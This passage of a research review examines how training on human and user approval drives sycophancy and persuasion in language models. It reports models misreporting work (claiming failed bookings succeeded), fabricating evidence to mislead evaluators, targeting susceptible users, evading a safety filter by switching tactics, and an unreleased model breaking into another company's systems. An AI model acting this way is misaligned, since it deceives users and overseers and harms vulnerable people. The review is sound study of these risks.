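The ratings favour agreement only weakly. For the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues graded 41,783 examples from three public collections of human preferences. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. In all three collections, the two replies were most often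 equally agreeable.

Some of this preference for agreement was also reasonable, because the user was sometimes right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred replies that pushed back.

Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users on replies to their own prompts. Its high margin fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that ratings are more biased when people rate replies to their own prompts, since they may share the mistake. But the collections differ in many other ways, so comparing them is not a proper test of the conjecture. If it is right, feedback from a chatbot's own users is riskier than feedback from paid raters.

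A weak preference can still have a large effect after strong training. Under the formula, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a reply's odds by 1.6 when β is 0.2 and by 7.4 when β is 0.05. Preference data can also make a model sycophantic without obviously rewarding sycophancy. This happened with OLMo 3 because of which models had written the replies in its data.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human ratings with written rules or AI judges, but AI judges can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave AI judges grading criteria built around values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the judges' scores. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played down the same values. The team had picked these values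 because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes made the model more sycophantic and sometimes less.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The effect of users' ratings on a commercial product became visible in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

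OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's more specific second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

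Giving more weight to user approval can make training favor flattery over accuracy, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives 0.9 to an accurate reply and 0.3 to a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs-up counts for 20% of the total, the accurate reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.42. At 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60.

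Thumbs-up data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. A company that trains a model on users' approval can't rely on approval to check whether the training has gone wrong.

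OpenAI said the model went beyond flattery by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Urging someone to act is an attempt to persuade them. But neither account reports whether the update changed what users believed or did, so the accounts are only suggestive evidence of persuasion.

Later work on commercial chatbots found similar problems with simple signs of approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of Meta's social chatbots, reports that predictions of thumbs-up ratings agreed well with the developers' main reward model when they compared versions of the chatbot, but were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so the predictor learned to favour them. The developers kept the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

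Approval can also rise without agreement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, because people tend to react warmly when they sign off. The trained models said goodbye more often, and the most heavily trained one answered gibberish with "Bye!" The trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

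There is strong evidence that training on approval can increase sycophancy. A mathematical analysis predicts when this will happen, experiments with real reward models support the prediction, and the effect appears to have occurred in a product with 500 million weekly users.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

A model can earn approval for a wrong answer by conceding to the user or by making the answer look right. The second is closer to persuasion because the evaluator may start with no opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval leads models to make wrong answers look right.

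The researchers trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a two-option question about a long text and argued for its choice. For this task, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs and earned a reward if the programs passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people usually checked code.

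The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text, while the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval of all answers (percentage points) | Approval of wrong answers before training | Approval of wrong answers after training |
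|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its fabrications more believable. In one case, it used invented quotations full of economic statistics to argue for a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

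Wen and colleagues then used a probe to try to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. The probe was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on their own model. A probe that detects deliberately planted deception may therefore miss misleading answers that a model learned from being rewarded for approval.

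#### What a later review found

The study became a common example of training that accidentally teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found serious problems. The software had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model hadn't received the text at all. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, there was almost nothing left to reward except convincing arguments.

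Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, but gave both models the full text. They also used a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study. When they shortened the text again and hid it from the reward model, but kept the other improvements, accuracy stayed near chance. Access to the text therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

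In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the review, Wen and colleagues reply that shortened texts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose because busy people can't check every answer against a long document. The second point has some force, since a customer who asks an AI about a 60-page contract probably won't read it. But the original paper didn't mention either restriction and presented its setup as ordinary practice.

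The review weakens the claim that standard training misleads people by default, but it doesn't overturn the finding that human evaluators approved far more of the wrong answers after training. The study is best read as evidence for the narrower claim that training can make errors more convincing to people when the reward can't depend on the truth. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues rewarded belief change directly in the courtroom experiments, models learned to fabricate evidence.

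Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so their repaired model may have become more accurate but also more convincing when it was wrong. Even then, people might accept fewer errors in total. Before training, the model got 51 questions in 100 wrong, and if people approved 46.7% of those answers, they would accept about 24 errors. After training, it got 28 wrong, and if people approved 70.2% of those, they would accept about 20.

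They also examined only one of the three settings in detail. In the programming task, the software cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases. The limit on answer length may also have encouraged denser code, which is harder to check. Nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with these problems fixed.

### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

The reviewers accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had already studied this incentive with feedback from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four simulated settings. In most of them, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and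 the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

Two of the settings mainly produced sycophancy. In one, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to keep gambling, drinking or stealing. It encouraged one simulated pharmacist to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. In the other, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, even extreme ones.

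The other two settings came closer to persuasion. In one, users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking for the first time. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the other setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but its booking tool always failed. The model learned to say that the booking had worked, or to make users doubt whether they wanted to go, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

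The original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations, and the harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds. The repeated calculation above would predict this for a rare tactic with a higher reward. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

#### Finding the few who reward it

Not every real user would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers mixed two kinds of simulated users. Some had profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings for encouragement. The others had profiles describing them as independent, and they preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

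The model learned to single out susceptible users even when the profile didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this difference even faster. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

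The problem is difficult to detect from averages when a model targets only susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model manipulates all of them, the other 98% still get acceptable advice. Models trained to target this small group scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding general safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

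Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Here, blocking one way of getting a high rating encouraged another that relied more on persuasion.

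All of these users were simulated, and the researchers concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as booking tools that always failed and people who reliably enjoyed smoking once they started. The study shows that a model can learn to manipulate whoever rewards it, but not how often this happens in real products or how many real people would respond as the simulated ones did.

#### User profiles in newer models

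Many assistants now store information about their users, which could help a model identify which of them reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree inappropriately with a particular fictional person. Such agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when that person's profile appeared directly before the message.

Some of this increase may come from social context in general, because an earlier conversation with a different fictional person also increased inappropriate agreement. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it. Each test covered a single reply to a prewritten message, so it couldn't detect the slow targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The tests also measured only how far the model moved toward the user.

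### Whether approval makes a model more persuasive

There is little evidence that training on approval makes models more persuasive in general. It might even make a model less persuasive with people who disagree with it. If users mark down replies that contradict them, the model learns to stop arguing, so it will rarely change anyone's mind.

Rewarding approval may encourage persuasion more when people have no firm view or can't judge the answer themselves. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in this position, as were the simulated users who wondered whether to try smoking, and so are many people who ask a chatbot about a contract, a symptom or a pension. They have no firm view for the model to agree with, so it earns a good rating by sounding right.

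Hackenburg and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an earlier one, which is the closest thing to evidence from a commercial model. But their study couldn't show whether training on approval had caused the gain, and both versions came before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues doesn't show whether training on approval increases persuasiveness either, because their preference training favoured arguments that had changed people's minds, not arguments that people liked.

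A direct test would train two copies of one model, only one of them with a reward for approval, and have each discuss the same claims with people who oppose them, are undecided or already agree. If rewarding approval mainly causes sycophancy, the copy trained for approval should strengthen the views of people who already agree and have little effect on those who are opposed. If it produces persuasion, that copy should move opposed and undecided people further toward the claims than the other copy, including toward false ones. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

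## Who can use a persuasion measure, and under what rules

Suppressing manipulation inside a model requires access to its weights, but making a model more persuasive can take as little as an account and enough money to generate several replies per turn.

| Use | Access to the model | Data | New listeners | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure belief shift | Ability to chat with it | None | Hundreds or thousands | Little |
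| Flag manipulation with a probe | Activations | Labelled examples | Some, to check the labels and the effect | Little per reply |
| Suppress manipulation in training | Weights | Labelled examples or a reliable auditor | Hundreds, before and after | Enough for further training |
| Instruct a model to persuade | Ability to chat with it | None | None | Little |
| Choose replies with a reward model | Ability to chat with it | Thousands of conversations with outcomes | None, once the data exist | A dozen or more replies per turn |
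| Fine-tune an open model to persuade | Weights, which anyone can download | Persuasive texts | None | Modest for a small model |

A developer who wants to show that suppressing a model's persuasiveness worked has to test the model on people. Someone misusing a model can skip that test or learn from their own records whether the model persuades, since a fraudster knows which victims paid and a shop knows which customers bought.

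### Whether defenders have an advantage

The developer of a closed model can read its activations, see its conversations and suspend accounts, and has the resources to monitor at scale. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI now runs classifiers on the activations of its most capable models at every token, which takes about 20% more computing power. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI introduced them after an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, so access to activations does not protect people unless the developer uses it. Nothing suggests that the classifiers detect persuasion.

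A few organisations other than the developers can now examine closed models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. Such assessors could in principle check whether a company was training its models to persuade, if their agreement covered it.

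None of this helps against a fraudster running an open model on their own computer. The developer never sees the fraudster's conversations, and a reward model can make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into it. Open models also help defenders, since most of the experiments on probes and steering used them, but those findings don't stop someone from retraining their own copy.

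A developer also has a harder task than a fraudster. The developer has to reduce manipulation without weakening the smoking adviser, while the fraudster doesn't care if training makes the model worse at everything else.

A fraudster's main difficulty is getting people to talk, and other defenders can help without access to the model. A messaging service can block accounts that contact thousands of strangers, and a bank can delay an unusual transfer and phone the customer. Developers have an advantage over outsiders who misuse their closed models, mostly because they control access. Against open models, defences probably work better at the point where the persuader contacts the target or collects the money.

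The developer could also misuse the measure. It has the weights, the computing power and the conversations, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was using them to make its model less persuasive or more.

### Studying persuasion in users' chats

The ethics of studying stored chats depend on what the company does with them. Counting how often users say a model has convinced them doesn't change anyone's conversation, but randomly assigning users to different models, which a fair comparison requires, does change their conversations. Having a model argue for a position without telling users, to see whether they change their minds, is an experiment on people, and they should be able to refuse it.

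Someone who writes "I'm open to changing my mind" has agreed to hear an argument, but not to let the company study whether the argument worked, much less use the result to make the next model more convincing. A clause in the terms of service is weak consent because few users read it. Facebook relied on its terms when it altered the news feeds of about 689,000 people to see whether emotions spread between users. The journal that published the study in 2014 later expressed concern that Facebook may not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

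Academic-style experiments avoid most of this problem. Google DeepMind (2026) describes recruiting and debriefing participants for its manipulation study. Debriefing matters most when the model has argued for something misleading, since some participants would otherwise leave believing it.

Privacy is also a concern, because the most useful chats are about politics, religion and health, and EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about all three. A record of which argument changed someone's mind is even more sensitive, because whoever holds it could use it to persuade that person again. Deleting names may not make the chats anonymous when people describe their jobs, illnesses and families. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only the topic, the user's ratings before and after the chat, and the model's version, but it would then lose the text needed to check whether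 the model had lied.

There is a strong argument for doing the research anyway. Data from ordinary use could help explain why laboratory experiments find large effects while field evidence mostly finds small ones. OpenAI argues in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations, that many risks of harmful manipulation are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release. A company that takes this view has to examine real conversations somehow to know whether its safeguards work.

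Companies also face a strong temptation to use persuasion measures for profit. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, which took months of paid experiments to collect. If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and one in 10,000 has a suitable conversation and rates their view before and after it, the company gets 50,000 conversations every week. The safety team could use them to look for manipulation, and another team could use the same conversations to sell subscriptions or sponsored products.

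On balance, this research is justified if users opt in separately from the terms of service, can withdraw, and learn afterwards what the company was testing. The company should also commit in advance not to use the results as a reward or as training examples for persuasion, and let an outsider check that it keeps this commitment. Otherwise, the safety research users take part in might also be product development. An opt-in sample would be less representative than the full logs, but random assignment within it would still allow a fair comparison between models.

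### Publishing datasets, reward models and code

Openness has already helped researchers correct mistakes in this field. Because Chandna and colleagues could examine the code, they were able to show that shortened texts had distorted an influential result about misleading answers. Blank and colleagues traced sycophancy in OLMo 3 to its source because the model's training data are public. Without publication, independent researchers would have to accept companies' accounts of how persuasive their models are, and companies would keep the best tools for themselves.

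Publication has also helped people train persuasive models. Dalmiere and colleagues made a small model more persuasive using the dataset of arguments that Anthropic released. They did this for research, but a fraudster could download the same file. Nobody can recall a dataset once people have copied it, whereas a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model.

The best case against publication applies mainly to material that is expensive to reproduce. A competent programmer could rebuild PROBE-RPO's turn-by-turn reward from its formula, so keeping the code secret would achieve little. Data on how real people responded are harder to replace. At an assumed £5 each, collecting 56,283 conversations would cost about £280,000, which is a serious obstacle for a small gang but not for a government or a large company. A trained reward model is even riskier to publish, because it turns those data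 into a tool that can rank new replies immediately.

Researchers should usually publish their methods, their evaluation code and the average effects for each model. They have good reason to share reward models trained on human belief change, and the conversations needed to build them, only with people who apply for access and agree not to train persuaders. Requiring applications favours established institutions, and may exclude an independent researcher who would have found the next bug. It also doesn't limit companies that have their own chat data. But it keeps the most useful shortcut to training a persuader away from people who couldn't afford to build it themselves.

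### What the companies have committed to

#### OpenAI

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories it would track under its *Preparedness Framework*, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model rated "Critical", the highest risk level, could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the persuasion category. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable with the tools available in about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it made the change because persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and many of them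 need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. It may fail immediacy, because a chatbot that gradually shifts political opinion does its damage over months, during which others could respond. It may also fail measurability, because researchers can measure how far beliefs shift but not how much of a shift would lead to a catastrophe. But some harms from persuasion might count as impossible to remedy, because a country can't easily rerun an election.

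OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would continue to study persuasion. But these measures don't replace a test before release. For tracked categories, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what the model could do if misused. Dropping persuasion from those categories removed that requirement, even though refusals can hide much of a model's ability to persuade, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o in the APE experiments showed.

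In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but denies that this frees OpenAI from responsibility. He wanted the company to keep persuasion at least as a "research category", a lower tier. This is a good objection, because OpenAI describes that tier as suitable for capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. That tier still covers one part of persuasion, since OpenAI's definition of "long-range autonomy", a research category, includes successful social engineering when a task needs it.

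Fortune (2025) collected other reactions to the update. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests matter for persuasion because even training on benign arguments made a model more willing to argue for conspiracy theories. Tracking a category may not achieve much by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new version, criticises it for generally not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

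OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, because of its models' cyber capabilities. It was still applying the existing version on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and appears not to have published a replacement by early December. It is unknown whether persuasion will return to the framework.

Meanwhile, regulation has led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with examples such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area. It does not yet estimate how severe or likely the harm from manipulation would be.

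OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, is stricter. In the October 2025 version, the company commits not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that these "red line" principles are unchanged in the October 2026 version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including human agency. It also includes a warning that a model optimising for immediate approval fails its users where they most need its help.

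That warning is relevant to the GPT-4o update, but it concerns how a model should behave. A company can therefore write it down and still use thumbs-up ratings in training. Models also don't always follow such documents. *SpecEval (2025)* audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

#### Google DeepMind

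Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

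Google tests new models before their first external release to see how close they are to its critical levels. If a model reached the critical level for manipulation, Google would have to assess its safeguards and document a case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing it. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a company representative describing a new suite of evaluations for manipulation. DeepMind's later experiments on people were part of the same effort.

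Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. Its framework sets no threshold for the level in points of belief shift. Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that reaches it, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other misuse and that society can defend itself. OpenAI made a similar argument for dropping the category, but Google concluded that it should keep testing. Google's conclusion seems better, since people can't prepare social defences against a capability nobody has measured.

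#### Anthropic

Anthropic deals with manipulation mainly through its models' character and its rules for customers. Under the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. One test in the document is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from running influence operations.

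Anthropic has measured persuasion in its research and published a dataset from that work, but its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, had no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 versions. Those versions set thresholds for weapons and AI research, but did not make any level of persuasiveness a reason to delay a release.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that manipulates people in a way that meets all of these conditions:

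- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

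A chatbot that invented evidence to talk pensioners into a fraudulent investment would probably meet every condition of the ban. One that steered shoppers toward a sponsored e-book might distort their choice, but losing the price of a book is hardly significant harm. The smoking adviser should be allowed if it is honest, and the European Commission's guidelines on the ban distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation.

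The law covers effects as well as objectives, so a company can't avoid liability just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's decisions. This matters for models that learn manipulation from users' ratings. It is less clear how a court would apply "purposefully" to a tactic that emerged in training without any employee choosing it.

Changing people's beliefs does not by itself violate the ban. A model could shift millions of people's views on immigration by 5 points without any of them making an identifiable decision that causes significant harm. The ban is therefore better suited to fraud than to gradual political influence.

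#### The code of practice

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

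The code's definition is broader than OpenAI's description in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which emphasises coordinated campaigns and the manipulation of public opinion. Under the code, a developer should also consider a model that spends weeks winning the trust of one minister or central banker, a case that monitoring for networks of fake accounts would not find.

Signatories also agree to define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do. OpenAI has left the tiers for manipulation undefined, which seems to conflict with this commitment. Developers can rank models before release with experiments that measure how much the models change people's beliefs, and Google's framework shows that a developer can at least describe a threshold in words. OpenAI is right, though, that such tests can't predict everything about influence operations, which also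 depend on accounts, audiences and money.

### Whether any rule covers training for persuasion

As of December 2026, the EU code comes closest to requiring a persuasion measure. Signatories commit to evaluating models for harmful manipulation and defining measurable risk tiers for it, but they can choose what to measure. A developer could count manipulative tactics, run experiments on belief shift or test the model on simulated listeners, and these methods can produce different results for the same model. The code applies only to the most capable models. Meta, whose open Llama models appear in many of the experiments, declined to sign it in 2025.

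None of these laws or company policies bars anyone from using a persuasion measure as a training target. Article 5 covers systems that people sell, supply or use, and the Act generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A company could train a model on belief change, as Wei and colleagues did, without breaking any EU rule on manipulation until it released or used the result. Even then, the violation would lie in how the system treated people. The company red lines also restrict what models may be used for and leave the choice of reward to the developer.

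Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes what the model is designed to optimise for, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer that rewarded a model in training for changing people's beliefs would have to record that there. The public has no right to see the documentation, and open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually has no such duty either, because the European Commission generally treats them as a new developer only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

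The requirement would also miss persuasion that nobody designed. A company that added thumbs-up ratings to its reward could accurately write that the model was optimised for user satisfaction. The AI Office would not know whether this had made the model more persuasive unless someone had measured belief shift before and after the change.
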